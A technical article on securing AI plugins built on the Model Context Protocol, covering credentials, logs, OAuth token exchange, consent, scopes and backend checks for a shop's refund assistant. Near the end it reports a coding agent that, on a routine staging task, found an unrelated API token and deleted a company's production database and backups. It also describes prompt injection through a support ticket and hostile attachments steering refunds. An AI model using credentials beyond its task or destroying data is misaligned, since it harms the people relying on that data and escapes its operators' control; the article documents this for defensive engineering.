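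Environment variables can also end up in places developers may not expect. Programs that the plugin starts normally inherit all of them, so if fetch_attachment starts an image converter, the converter receives the payment key. The developer can prevent this by passing the converter only the variables it needs. An attacker who can run commands in the plugin is likely to search the environment for credentials, and some crash reports also include environment variables.

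A secrets manager is a service that stores credentials in encrypted form, releases each one only to permitted programs and records who read it. Staff can replace a key in one place and check the records after a suspected theft. The plugin still needs another credential to prove its identity to the manager. On a cloud machine, the metadata service can supply a temporary one.

Most people who run a plugin on a laptop have no secrets manager. Trail of Bits recommends storing keys in the operating system's credential store, such as the macOS keychain, over a file that only its owner can read. The store encrypts keys, so they are less likely to leak through a misplaced backup or a flaw in another program that exposes files.

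The two methods can also work together. Astrix Security, which sells credential management, released an open-source wrapper that fetches a key from Amazon's secrets manager and starts the MCP server with the key in an environment variable. This way, no configuration file needs to contain the key, and the server doesn't have to change. But the running server and anything it starts can still read the key, and a server that runs for weeks keeps the old key after staff replace it. A broker that reads the key for each request avoids both problems but takes more work to build.

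Experts disagree about whether the client or the server should hold the key. GitGuardian advises that clients own the secrets and servers request them when needed. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* calls passing credentials through the client the safest method in theory, and gives the example of an OAuth token that stays in a vault while the client only refers to it. But when an MCP server obtains a user's authorization for a third-party service, the Model Context Protocol forbids passing those credentials through the client.

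How to protect a key depends partly on where the plugin runs. On a laptop, the host usually starts the plugin and supplies its environment, so hiding the key from the host achieves little. A remote plugin may serve many clients that its operator has never examined, and any client that handled the payment key could log or leak it. The shop's assistant runs on the shop's servers, where a secrets manager and a broker are worth the effort.

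### Logs that leave out the key

Investigators need detailed logs after an attack. NVIDIA recommends recording the text that triggered each call, the parameters, the user's authorization details, the request to the outside service and its result. Saving whole requests would put keys in the log, but the authorization details NVIDIA lists, such as the method, the expiry time and the user's name, can be recorded without the key.

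Kenney and colleagues advise removing authorization headers, cookies, secrets in web addresses, and signed links, which open a file for anyone who has them. What remains should include the connector's name, the decision to allow or refuse the call, and an identifier that links related entries. The safest way to do this is to choose the fields to record:

```python
log.info("refund order=%s amount=%s outcome=%s request=%s",
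         order_id, amount, outcome, request_id)
```

A filter that searches the finished log for known key formats is a useful second layer, since libraries write their own log entries. URLs need particular attention because servers and proxies routinely record them. The Model Context Protocol bars access tokens from the query string, but some services, like FRED, still require a key there.

Developers can test for leaked credentials with the marker technique from the study of agent skills. They give the plugin a fake key containing a unique word, run normal and failing calls, and search the logs, error messages and tool results for that word. Failing calls matter most because error handlers often record more than the code that handles successful calls.

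### How many keys are static or already public

Astrix's *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports that 53 percent of open-source MCP servers rely on static API keys or personal access tokens, which remain valid until someone replaces them. Only 8.5 percent use OAuth. Of the servers that use API keys, 79 percent read them from environment variables.

These are rough estimates. A language model read the introductory README files of 5,205 GitHub repositories, and about 30 percent of the repositories were not real MCP servers. The model could not identify the credential type for 26.4 percent of servers. Skverer also doubts the model's finding that 88 percent of servers need credentials. Still, the gap between static keys and OAuth is wide enough that it would remain even if many servers were misclassified. The gap exists partly because some downstream services do not offer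 OAuth.

GitGuardian found 24,008 different credentials in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 of them, or 8.8 percent, worked. The number that worked was probably higher, because the company cannot automatically test every kind of credential. Some popular setup guides contributed to these leaks by showing users how to put keys on the command line or in a settings file that they might later publish. MCP files are a tiny part of the wider problem, since GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new hardcoded secrets in public GitHub commits that year.

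*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) gives a partial estimate of what share of configuration files contain a key, which this count does not show. Among 5,659 sample configurations that developers had posted on the registry mcp.so, the researchers found nine GitHub tokens, five of which still worked in July 2025. The rate is low, but it covers only GitHub tokens, and a working token could do unusual harm. It could give an attacker write access to the developer's public repositories, and so a way to change the plugin that other people install. When the researchers repeated the search after reporting the leak, they found only one token, which had expired.

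### Replacing keys before and after a leak

More than 64 percent of the leaked credentials that GitGuardian had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026. The company attributes this to fear of breaking programs that use them. A team may have copied one key into build systems, container images and several repositories, and it cannot safely revoke the key without finding every program that uses it.

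The shop can rotate keys regularly without interrupting refunds if the payment service allows two keys at once. It creates a new key, stores it in the secrets manager and waits until the broker is using it. Staff then check that nothing still uses the old key before revoking it. If each plugin has its own key, replacing one cannot break the others. After a leak, the shop should revoke the old key first, even though refunds may stop for a few minutes.

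Short-lived tokens limit the damage from a leak that nobody notices. A token that expires after 15 minutes is of little use to someone who finds it in last week's log. Before the July 2026 revision, the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules recommended short lifetimes for this reason. They also required authorization servers to replace the refresh tokens of public clients, programs such as desktop applications that cannot store a secret securely. Refresh tokens need as much protection as a static key because whoever holds one may be able to keep obtaining new access tokens.

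Deleting a leaked key from a file or chat is worthwhile but does not disable the key. If a customer's conversation has ever contained the payment key, the shop has to assume that copies exist in the saved history, the host's logs and perhaps the model provider's records, so it has to revoke the key.

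## Acting with the right user's authority

A valid credential identifies the calling program to a downstream service, but not necessarily the person the program is working for. Suppose the shop also offers the order-support plugin to its staff, and has put an order service in front of the database to control who can read what. A trainee is allowed to look up orders from households but not from wholesale buyers, whose prices are confidential. The trainee asks about an order that happens to belong to a hotel chain, and the model calls find_orders. Whether the trainee sees the hotel's prices depends on whose permissions the plugin uses.

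### One search with three kinds of permission

With a shared service account, the plugin logs in to the order service under its own name, no matter which user is asking. The account can read every order, so the service returns the hotel's order, and only a check in the plugin's own code can keep the trainee from seeing it. If a developer forgets this check in one tool, every member of staff can use that tool to read any order. The service's log records the plugin's name but not the trainee's.

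The customer version of find_orders uses one shared database account and a customer number that the plugin takes from the session. This is safe as long as every query includes that number. A shared account also suits jobs that have no user, such as a nightly stock count.

Alternatively, the plugin can use the trainee's own access token, a credential the shop's authorization server issues after the trainee logs in. The order service then treats the request as the trainee's and refuses it, even if the plugin's developer forgot the check. But the service can't distinguish a search the trainee ran by hand from one the model wrote after reading a hostile message, so the shop can't set stricter rules for the assistant than for the trainee.

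A delegated token identifies the trainee as the user and the plugin as the program acting for them. The order service still refuses the search, because the trainee has no right to the hotel's order. The service can also apply rules to the plugin, for example by letting managers export customer lists by hand but never through the assistant. The log shows both names, so an investigator can tell which searches came through the plugin.

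*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, supports both impersonation, where a token identifies only the user, and delegation, where the program keeps its own identity.

### Hardy's confused deputy

A plugin with a shared account can become a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time.

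Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a system folder, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files there. The same folder held the billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

Checking the file name would have been a poor fix because some users had legitimate reasons to write to the system folder, and the billing file was not the only sensitive file in it. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler held authority from two sources, the company and the user, and could not specify which to use for a particular file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two.

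Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry the permission to use it. To make the compiler use the billing file, the user would have had to give it a capability for that file, and they didn't have one. An access token is less precise because it doesn't normally identify a single order, but it has a similar advantage. If the plugin searches with the trainee's permission, its developer doesn't need to predict every order the trainee should not see.

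Passing along the user's permissions does not help if hostile text controls how the plugin uses them. Willison (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, summarizes a demonstration against Atlassian's MCP server. An outsider submitted a support ticket containing hidden instructions. When an employee used an AI tool on the ticket, the instructions ran with the employee's privileges and could copy internal data into the ticket, where the outsider could read it.

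### How a remembered consent lets an attacker in

MCP servers that connect to another company's service have a confused-deputy problem of their own. Suppose the shop's plugin also reads invoices from an accounting service. The accounting company knows the plugin by a single client ID, the identifier by which an authorization server recognizes a program. Several AI applications can use the plugin, and each of them registers with it separately. The Model Context Protocol guidance describes how an attack on this arrangement works:

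1. An employee connects to the accounting service through the plugin. The accounting company's authorization server asks for consent, the employee agrees, and the server stores a cookie in the browser so that it need not ask again.
2. The attacker registers a new client with the plugin and gives their own website as its return address.
3. The attacker sends the employee a link that starts a login for this client.
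4. The employee clicks. The authorization server finds the cookie, recognizes the plugin's client ID and skips the consent page.
5. The server sends the plugin a one-time code, which the plugin exchanges for a token to the accounting service.
6. The plugin issues a code of its own and sends it to the return address of the client that started the login, which is the attacker's website.
7. The attacker exchanges this code for a token to the plugin, and can now read the invoices as the employee.

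The employee consented only to the plugin, and the accounting company cannot see which client is connecting through it. MCP also requires PKCE, which lets only the party who started a login redeem its code. PKCE doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker started the login by preparing the link.

The plugin can stop the attack by recording consent for each client separately. Before it contacts the accounting company, it checks whether this employee has approved this client. If not, it shows its own page with the client's name, the permissions requested and the return address. The employee, who clicked a link and expected no such question, can then refuse. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires this consent for servers that share one client ID among dynamically registered clients.

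If the plugin remembers the employee's decision in a cookie, it must tie the cookie to the particular client, or it will repeat the accounting company's mistake. The return address must match the registered one exactly. The plugin must also wait until the employee agrees before creating the login's state value, a random number that links the browser's return to the original request. Otherwise, an attacker can build a link that bypasses the consent page.

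### Login flaws in ChatGPT plugins

Similar mistakes affected the first generation of LLM plugins. In June 2023, according to TechTarget, researchers at Salt Labs found flaws in how ChatGPT plugins handled logins. Salt Security (2024), which runs Salt Labs, published the flaws on 13 March 2024, after the developers had fixed them. The researchers saw no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

The first flaw was in ChatGPT itself. Users approved a new plugin with a code, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT plugin flaws could have allowed hackers to take over other accounts* explains that an attacker could send a user the code for a malicious plugin. The plugin would then receive everything the victim typed, including any passwords. A state value prevents this kind of attack because the attacker's code does not match any login that the victim's browser started.

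PluginLab, a service for building plugins, did not properly authenticate users. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker could have used this flaw to take over a victim's GitHub account through the AskTheCode plugin, without the victim clicking anything. Several other plugins did not check the return address during login. Salt Labs demonstrated this second flaw on Charts, a plugin by Kesem AI. A victim who clicked a prepared link could lose the account connected to the plugin.

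The OAuth standards covered state values and return addresses before ChatGPT had plugins. The MCP specification now repeats these requirements, so developers who have never read the OAuth documents can at least find them there.

### Why a plugin must not accept or forward other services' tokens

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. An authorization server can limit a token to a particular service, called its audience, but the limit has no effect unless services check the audience of the tokens they receive.

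Suppose the trainee also uses a room-booking plugin run by an outside company. That plugin receives a token for the trainee from the shop's authorization server. If the order-support plugin accepted every genuine token from that server, the outside company could present the trainee's booking token and search the shop's orders. MCP therefore requires a server to reject any token that was not issued for it.

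MCP also forbids token passthrough, in which a server forwards the token it received to a downstream service. Passthrough works only if the order service accepts the same token as the plugin, so a client holding that token could call the order service directly and bypass the plugin's checks and limits. The developers of the plugin and the order service might also each assume that the other service verifies the token, so neither does.

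Forwarding the token also makes investigations harder. The order service's log may show the wrong program as the source of a request, and the plugin may be unable to tell its clients apart if it can't read the token. Someone with a stolen token could extract data through such a plugin.

The rule is useful even for a shop that runs both the plugin and the order service, because separating the tokens at the start is easier than changing every client afterwards. Passthrough does save some code, but the shop may later connect the plugin to a service it doesn't run. According to the Model Context Protocol guidance, a server that only forwards requests today may also need its own security controls later.

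### Exchanging the user's token for a narrower one

The plugin needs a separate token for the order service. If both trust the same authorization server, it can use token exchange, which Jones and colleagues standardized as RFC 8693. After verifying that the trainee's token is valid and has the plugin as its audience, the plugin sends it to the authorization server with a request like this:

```python
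ACCESS_TOKEN = "urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token"

def order_service_token(user_token, plugin_token):
    reply = httpx.post(
        "https://login.example.com/token",
        auth=(PLUGIN_ID, PLUGIN_SECRET),
        data={
            "grant_type":
                "urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange",
            "subject_token": user_token,
            "subject_token_type": ACCESS_TOKEN,
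            "actor_token": plugin_token,
            "actor_token_type": ACCESS_TOKEN,
            "resource": "https://orders.example.com",
            "scope": "orders:read",
        },
        timeout=10,
    )
    reply.raise_for_status()
    return reply.json()["access_token"]
```

The subject token identifies the trainee, and the actor token identifies the plugin. The resource is the service the plugin is trying to call, and the scope lists the actions it requests there. The plugin also logs in with its own ID and secret. Otherwise, anyone who stole the trainee's token could trade it for tokens to other services.

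The authorization server checks both tokens and decides whether the plugin may act for the trainee. The trainee's token can itself contain a list entry, called may_act, that identifies the permitted program. If the server agrees, it issues a new token with contents like these:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://orders.example.com",
  "sub": "trainee-417",
  "act": { "sub": "order-support-plugin" },
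  "scope": "orders:read",
  "exp": 1796473260
}
```

Here "aud" is the audience, "sub" is the user and "act" is the program acting for them. The order service verifies the token's signature, audience and expiry time, then checks whether trainee 417 may read the order. If the order service calls a delivery service, it can exchange the token again. The new token lists the order service as the current actor and nests the plugin inside that entry as an earlier actor. The delivery service can use the earlier entry for its records but must ignore it when deciding on access.

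Exchanging a token leaves the original valid and creates no lasting link between it and the new one. If the shop dismisses the trainee and revokes their login token, the order token may keep working until it expires. The standard's worked example gives the new token a one-minute lifetime, which makes this much less of a problem.

Token exchange also works only if the authorization server supports it. Under the standard, issuing tokens with two identities is optional for each server, and an outside payment company will probably not accept tokens from the shop's server. In that case, the plugin has to send the user to the payment company's login page and keep the resulting token on the server side. In an April draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) notes that existing standards do not define a consistent way to represent delegation across token types. If a shop builds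 on the "act" field today, another company's service may ignore it.

### Stating where a token will be used

The resource field also has its own standard, RFC 8707, *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*. Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig explain there that an authorization server can restrict a token to one service only if it knows where the client intends to use the token. Scopes often don't show this, because a scope such as "email" describes a kind of access and could apply at several services.

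A client can list several resources in one request, but Campbell and colleagues encourage listing only one. If a token covers both the order service and the payment service, every scope in it applies at both, and either service could use the token to call the other. With separate tokens, an attacker who breaks into the order service finds no token there that works at the payment service.

Since its June 2025 version, the Model Context Protocol has required clients to include the resource field, even when the authorization server does not support it. Such a server may issue a token with no useful audience, so the order-support plugin has to check the audience of every token it receives and refuse any token that lacks the right one, even if the client followed the rules.

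### Asking for narrow scopes when a task needs them

A token issued for the right user and the right service can still grant too much access. The best-known example is the server that connects MCP clients to GitHub. In its May 2026 guidance, the NSA describes how users of this server give its tools blanket access to act on their behalf, which can include reading and writing to all their repositories, public and private. Malicious or compromised tools could then copy the contents of a private repository into a public one without the user's knowledge.

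A token limited to the public repository would have prevented this, and a read-only token would have prevented at least the publishing step. Checking the user's identity would not have prevented it, because the user was entitled to read the private repository and write to the public one.

MCP's authorization rules let a client start with few permissions and request more when a task needs them. The trainee's assistant might begin with a token for reading orders. If the trainee has since qualified to issue refunds and asks for one, the plugin answers the first attempt with an error that identifies the missing scope:

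```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
    scope="refunds:create",
    resource_metadata="https://plugin.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
```

The client then asks the authorization server for a new token and retries the call. The server may ask the user for consent at this point, when the reason for the extra permission is easy to understand. A long list of permissions at installation is harder to judge, and the Model Context Protocol guidance warns that some users decline it altogether.

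The plugin's developer has to be careful about which scopes the plugin advertises, because clients request every scope in its published list if its first refusal does not specify one. If the developer lists every scope for completeness, the plugin will then receive tokens that grant all of them.

Permissions also accumulate. Under the July 2026 rules in the Model Context Protocol specification, a client that needs an extra scope should request it together with all the scopes it had before, so that other tasks keep working. Over time, the assistant's token may cover most of what the plugin can do. The shop can limit this by keeping token lifetimes short and by requesting only orders:read in the token exchange for find_orders, whatever the incoming token permits.

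A scope describes a type of action, not particular records. A token with orders:read doesn't give the trainee the right to read the hotel's order, so the order service still has to check whether the trainee may access each record.

### What changed in authorization in July 2026

*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists six refinements to authorization in the July 2026 version of MCP. One is the rule on keeping earlier scopes. Another explains how clients can request refresh tokens, which let an agent continue a long task after its access token expires. The others clarify how clients find the right authorization server and how the two identify each other.

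The most important of these for security addresses the mix-up attack. An MCP client may use dozens of authorization servers, and an attacker who controls one of them can try to make the client send that server a code that an honest server issued. PKCE does not help, because the client sends its secret to the attacker along with the code. The client must now record which server it is contacting before it opens the user's browser. If the reply contains the issuer's identifier, the client compares it with the recorded server and stops if they differ. MCP only recommends that authorization servers include the identifier, so the client gets no protection when an honest server omits it. The maintainers expect to make the identifier mandatory in a later version.

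The new version also prevents a client from reusing its credentials for one authorization server with another. It deprecates dynamic registration, which lets the attacker in the accounting example add a new client, but MCP keeps the feature for older authorization servers. The replacement for dynamic registration identifies a client by a web address where the authorization server can read a description of the client, so an attacker must control a website to invent a client.

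Attackers may still be able to impersonate a client. Programs on a user's computer usually receive their authorization codes at a local address, and a web address cannot prove which program is listening there. An attacker's program could present a well-known client's identity, and the user would see that client's name on the consent page. Authorization servers must therefore display the host name of the return address clearly, and should add a warning if the address is local.

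Tabata stresses that none of this is new to OAuth and that companies can apply their existing practices. In *MCP's Auth Hardening*, the security vendor Tigera welcomes all six changes but points out that they secure the connection between client and server, and that the specification still doesn't cover delegation, audit or the authorization of each request. Both are right. The specification requires the order-support plugin to obtain a separate token for the order service, but the shop must decide whether that token names the trainee, the plugin or both. MCP also leaves authorization as a whole optional.

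### Binding state handles to the user

Since MCP dropped sessions, the plugin keeps track of a half-finished refund through a handle that the model passes back. If the plugin accepts any existing handle, another customer who obtains or guesses this one can submit or change the refund.

The first major change listed in the Model Context Protocol is the removal of sessions. Descope, which sells login software, argues that this change moved the risk of hijacking into application code, where developers don't think to protect a handle because it looks like a business object. Order numbers have the same problem, but developers have been warned about them for decades.

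MCP forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. The plugin should generate handles at random, let them expire, and store each one under the user's verified identity:

```python
def save_refund(claims, refund):
    handle = secrets.token_urlsafe(32)
    key = (claims["iss"], claims["sub"], handle)
    store.set(key, refund, expires_in=600)
    return handle

def load_refund(claims, handle):
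    refund = store.get((claims["iss"], claims["sub"], handle))
    if refund is None:
        raise ValueError("This refund is not available.")
    return refund
```

The plugin reads the claims from the access token after verifying it, so neither the model nor the client can choose them. The key includes the token's issuer because two authorization servers might give different people the same user number. A customer who presents someone else's handle gets the same reply as one who presents a handle that never existed.

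Random handles are not enough by themselves, because the handle is in the model's context and hostile text might cause the model to put it in a link or an email. The plugin looks up the handle under the caller's identity, so a leaked handle is useless to anyone else.

### Asana's exposure of customer data

Asana, which sells project-planning software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025. Asana says the server lets AI applications search a company's projects and create tasks in them. On 4 June, Asana discovered a bug in the server that could expose one organization's data to users in another.

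In a notice to customers quoted by the security company UpGuard (2025), Asana confirmed the bug and said it did not result from a hack. The data could include tasks, project details, comments and uploaded files. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports Asana's estimate that the bug affected about 1,000 customers. Asana took the server offline and fixed the code. The service was back by 17 June, according to Jessica Lyons in The Register.

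The bug in Asana's AI feature existed for a month, and TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* describes the platform as leaking data throughout. However, UpGuard found no indication that anyone viewed another company's data. Asana evidently couldn't rule this out, since it asked customers to look for such data and delete it.

Asana has not explained the coding error, as Lyons notes, so nobody outside can tell which check failed. Several mistakes could produce the same result, such as a cache that stores results without the customer's name or a query that omits the company's number. For services with many customers, Campbell and colleagues recommend including the customer in the resource address, for example as part of its path. A token for one company is then invalid at another company's address, but a cache could still return the wrong company's results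 to a correct request.

UpGuard advises keeping detailed logs and strictly separating customers from one another. Asana offered customers logs for their own MCP users to help them look for signs of exposure. A plugin that logs only its own service account could not have provided these per-user logs.

### Asking the user in the middle of a call

A hostile attachment might prompt the model to request a refund that the customer never wanted. Using the correct user's token cannot stop this, because the request is still valid. Only the customer knows that they didn't ask for the refund, so the plugin has to ask them to confirm it.

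Since July 2026, an MCP tool does this by returning an interim result, marked "input_required", with its question. The client shows the question to the user and sends the original call again with the answer. For a $40 refund on the kettle, the exchange would work like this:

1. The model calls issue_refund, and the plugin runs all its usual checks.
2. The plugin stores the order number, the amount and the customer's identity under a random identifier. It returns the identifier with a question: "Refund $40.00 for the kettle in order 10428831 to your original card?"
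3. The client shows the question, and the customer agrees.
4. The client repeats the call with the answer and the identifier.
5. The plugin compares the repeated call with what it stored, marks the identifier as used and requests the refund.

The comparison is necessary because the second call is a complete new request. Without it, a faulty or hostile client could get approval for $40 and then submit $400. The plugin should also write the question itself, using the shop's records. If the model wrote it, the hostile attachment could influence the wording, and the customer might approve a request misdescribed as a "routine address check".

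Under the new version, servers may ask the user questions only while handling a request from that user's client. Earlier versions recommended this but did not require it. Descope considers the rule a useful defence against phishing, because a server can no longer show a login prompt unless the client has sent it a request. Hostile text can still cause the client to send that request.

The plugin also has to trust the client to show the question. A compromised client could answer "yes" by itself, and a user might have set an uncompromised one to approve everything. For a large payment, the shop can instead send the customer to its own website to log in and confirm, so the approval never passes through the client. MCP already uses this method for entering API keys.

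People may get used to confirmation prompts and approve them without reading, particularly staff who see the same dialog all day, so a confirmation should never replace a check that code can do. For example, code should catch a refund that exceeds the price of the kettle, so that the customer doesn't have to notice it. Approving without reading is less likely when the questions are rare and specific. A customer who was asking about a delivery date and then sees a question about a refund has good reason to stop.

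Approvals can also become outdated. The NSA warns that an MCP server a user has approved can often change what it does, or what data it can reach, without a new request for consent. The host can reduce this risk by tying the approval to one version of the tool's description and asking again when the description changes. But a remote server's code can change while its description stays the same, so the user's general approval of a plugin should not count as approval of each refund.

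The shop can keep questions rare by asking only before actions that move money, disclose data to outsiders or are hard to undo. For refunds under $5, it may skip the question and instead limit how much the assistant can refund each customer per month.

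## Why the services behind a plugin need equal protection

When issue_refund calls the payment service, it sends a valid credential, an order number and an amount. The plugin may already have checked the order's owner, compared the amount with the price and asked the customer to confirm. The payment service should still repeat some of this work, because it has no way to verify that the plugin did it, and some requests never pass through the plugin.

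Suppose the shop runs the payment service itself, and the service passes approved refunds to an outside card company.

### How a bad request gets past the plugin

The simplest way for a plugin's checks to fail is for a developer to leave one out by mistake. If a developer adds a bulk-refund tool and forgets to copy the ownership check from issue_refund, only the payment service can still refuse a refund on someone else's order. An attacker who takes over the plugin, perhaps through a command injection flaw, can also bypass its checks.

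Some requests reach the service without going through the plugin. An agent that can run commands may find a credential on the computer and call the service directly, as happened at the software company PocketOS in April 2026. Someone who steals the plugin's token can call the service from their own machine. The plugin is also rarely the only caller. For example, a shop's website, returns desk and nightly accounting job might all use the same payment service, and rules in the plugin don't apply to them.

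The plugin may also lack the facts it needs. It can look up the price of a toaster, but the payment service holds the record of how much the shop charged the customer's card and how much it has since refunded.

The case for giving a service its own protection is strongest for shared services that move money, delete things or hold many people's data. Repeating the plugin's checks in the service does little against a stolen token, because a thief can send requests that pass all of them. Limiting how much one token can do helps more. Some services need very little protection of their own. A public weather service, for example, gives everyone the same forecast, so it has no private records to guard. A database file that only the plugin opens cannot check its callers, because whoever controls the plugin controls the file.

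### Complete mediation

These checks apply the principle of complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it as one of eight principles for designing secure systems. The principle covers recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it requires a reliable way to identify the source of every request.

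Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier permission check, because a person's authority can change. If the payment service stores a trainee's refund permission for an hour and the shop dismisses the trainee at noon, the trainee may still be able to issue refunds until one o'clock.

In one of their examples, an airline might let a reservation agent make or cancel bookings for people whose names the agent can supply, but withhold the full list of reservations. The order service could similarly let the order-support plugin search one customer's orders but not everyone's.

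Applying the principle of complete mediation to plugins, OWASP advises developers to put authorization in downstream systems instead of letting the model decide what is allowed, and to validate every request a plugin sends to those systems against security policy. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* recommends that backend services have their own authentication, authorization and input validation. It also recommends checking the parameters the model generates before any action runs, so the service's checks supplement the plugin's.

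### Checking the particular record

If the payment service checks only that the plugin may issue refunds, it will pay a refund on any order in the shop. Object-level authorization means checking that the caller may use the specific record requested, not just that type of record. Here, the service must check that the customer owns the order. It should take the customer's identity from a verified token, not from the request body.

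Developers have to remember this check in every operation that takes a record number, including dull ones such as reprinting a receipt. The database can provide a fallback. PostgreSQL, for example, has row-level security, which adds a condition to every query on a table:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders
    FOR SELECT TO order_search
    USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id')::bigint);
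```

The order_search account can now read only rows that match app.customer_id, which fixed code sets from the customer's session at the start of each transaction. If a developer writes a new query and leaves out the customer condition, the query still returns only that customer's orders.

If the code doesn't fill in the setting, the query fails. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this kind of default. People soon complain about a mistake that refuses them access, but they may not notice one that grants it.

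By default, PostgreSQL does not apply the database rule to the table's owner, and administrators always bypass it, so the plugin must not connect as either. The rule also gives little protection against SQL injection, so the plugin still needs parameterized queries. An attacker who can run their own SQL on the connection can change the setting to another customer's number.

### A $400 refund on an $80 payment

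Suppose a customer orders five toasters at $80 each. Four are out of stock, so the shop sends one and charges $80. The plugin checks refunds against a copy of the order database that the shop updates overnight, and the copy still shows a total of $400.

That afternoon the customer reports that the toaster doesn't work, and the model requests a refund of $400. The amount is below the $500 limit in the plugin's schema and matches the total in the copy, and the order belongs to this customer, so every check in the plugin passes. Only the payment service can reject the refund, because it has a record of the $80 charge.

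The main part of the service could look like this:

```python
def create_refund(caller, user, key, order_id, cents):
    if type(cents) is not int or cents <= 0:
        raise Refused("The amount is not valid.")

    with db.transaction():
        payment = db.one(
            "SELECT id, customer_id, captured, refunded "
            "FROM payments WHERE order_id = %s FOR UPDATE",
            (order_id,))
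        if payment is None or not may_refund(user, payment):
            raise Refused("This order is not available for a refund.")

        earlier = db.one(
            "SELECT id, payment_id, cents FROM refunds "
            "WHERE caller = %s AND key = %s",
            (caller, key))
        if earlier:
            if (earlier.payment_id, earlier.cents) != (payment.id, cents):
                raise Refused("This key belongs to a different refund.")
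            return earlier.id

        if cents > payment.captured - payment.refunded:
            raise Refused("The amount exceeds what is left of the payment.")

        refund_id = db.insert_refund(payment.id, caller, user.id, key, cents)
        db.add_to_refunded(payment.id, cents)
        return refund_id
```

The service reads the caller and the user from the verified token. It then looks up the payment, checks who owns it and compares the requested amount with what is left of the $80.

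The service validates the refund amount again because the value can change after the plugin's own check. The plugin's schema uses dollars, but the payment service uses whole cents. If a bug in the plugin converts the amount twice, an $80 refund becomes 800,000 cents, or $8,000. The schema check misses this error because it runs before the conversion, but the service catches it by comparing the refund with the payment.

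### The same refund sent three times

Suppose the model now requests the correct $80, but the payment service is slow and the plugin stops waiting after 10 seconds. The timeout doesn't show whether the refund went through, so the plugin retries twice.

| Attempt | What the plugin receives | Total paid if the service treats each request as new | Total paid if the service recognizes the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
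| 1 | No reply within 10 seconds | $80 | $80 |
| 2 | No reply within 10 seconds | $160 | $80 |
| 3 | Confirmation of a refund | $240 | $80 |

The third column shows a service that compares each request only with the original charge. Each request is for $80, which doesn't exceed the $80 the customer paid, so the service pays all three.

Subtracting earlier refunds, as the code above does, would stop the second payment. But the service would return a message that nothing was left to refund, and the model might generate a reply saying the shop had refused when the money was already on its way. Smaller refunds would still repeat. If the shop had agreed to refund $20 for a dented toaster, the service would pay three separate requests for it, because the $60 total is less than $80.

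The service therefore needs idempotency, which means that repeating a request has no further effect. Developers usually achieve this with an idempotency key, a unique identifier that the caller sends with the request. The service stores the key with the refund. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the earlier result without issuing another refund.

The plugin has to create one key for each approved refund and use it for every attempt. If it generates the key when it sends the request, each retry gets a new key and the service treats the retry as a new refund. The model shouldn't write the key either, because it may write a different one when it calls the tool again. A key built from the order number and the amount would block a genuine second refund of $20 for another fault. The plugin already stores each refund awaiting the customer's approval under a random identifier, which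 can also serve as the key.

If two refund requests arrive together, the service could check both against the same available $80 and approve both. "FOR UPDATE" in the code prevents this by making requests for the same payment run one at a time. The database should also forbid two refunds with the same caller and key.

This function only records the refund. A separate job sends it to the card company, with the refund's ID as the idempotency key. Without that key, a timeout between the shop and the card company could cause the same double payment.

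### An internal API built for one caller

Suppose the payment service originally had only one caller, a web page at the returns desk. The page showed a refund button only on orders that the clerk could handle, filled in the amount itself and disabled the button after one click. The service never received another customer's order number, an excessive amount or a repeated request, so nobody noticed that it would have accepted all of them.

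When a developer connects issue_refund to the same service, the page's restrictions no longer apply. The model can combine any order number with any amount, and the plugin can repeat a request any number of times. Saltzer and Schroeder explained that errors that open unwanted access paths go unnoticed because normal use rarely includes attempts at improper access. A service that has worked for years behind one restrictive web page has therefore had little testing against improper requests.

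The cloud hosting company Railway had an API that ran commands from any caller that proved its identity, according to the company's own account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Automated deployment scripts had long relied on this. People who deleted a storage volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions through the API took effect immediately.

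### How an agent deleted PocketOS's production data

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms and kept its database on Railway. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Crane describes an incident on 24 April 2026. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes. It encountered a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume.

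To carry out the deletion, the agent searched for an API token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage its web domains. The agent sent the request directly to Railway's API, which deleted the production database and the backups on the same volume in nine seconds. The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

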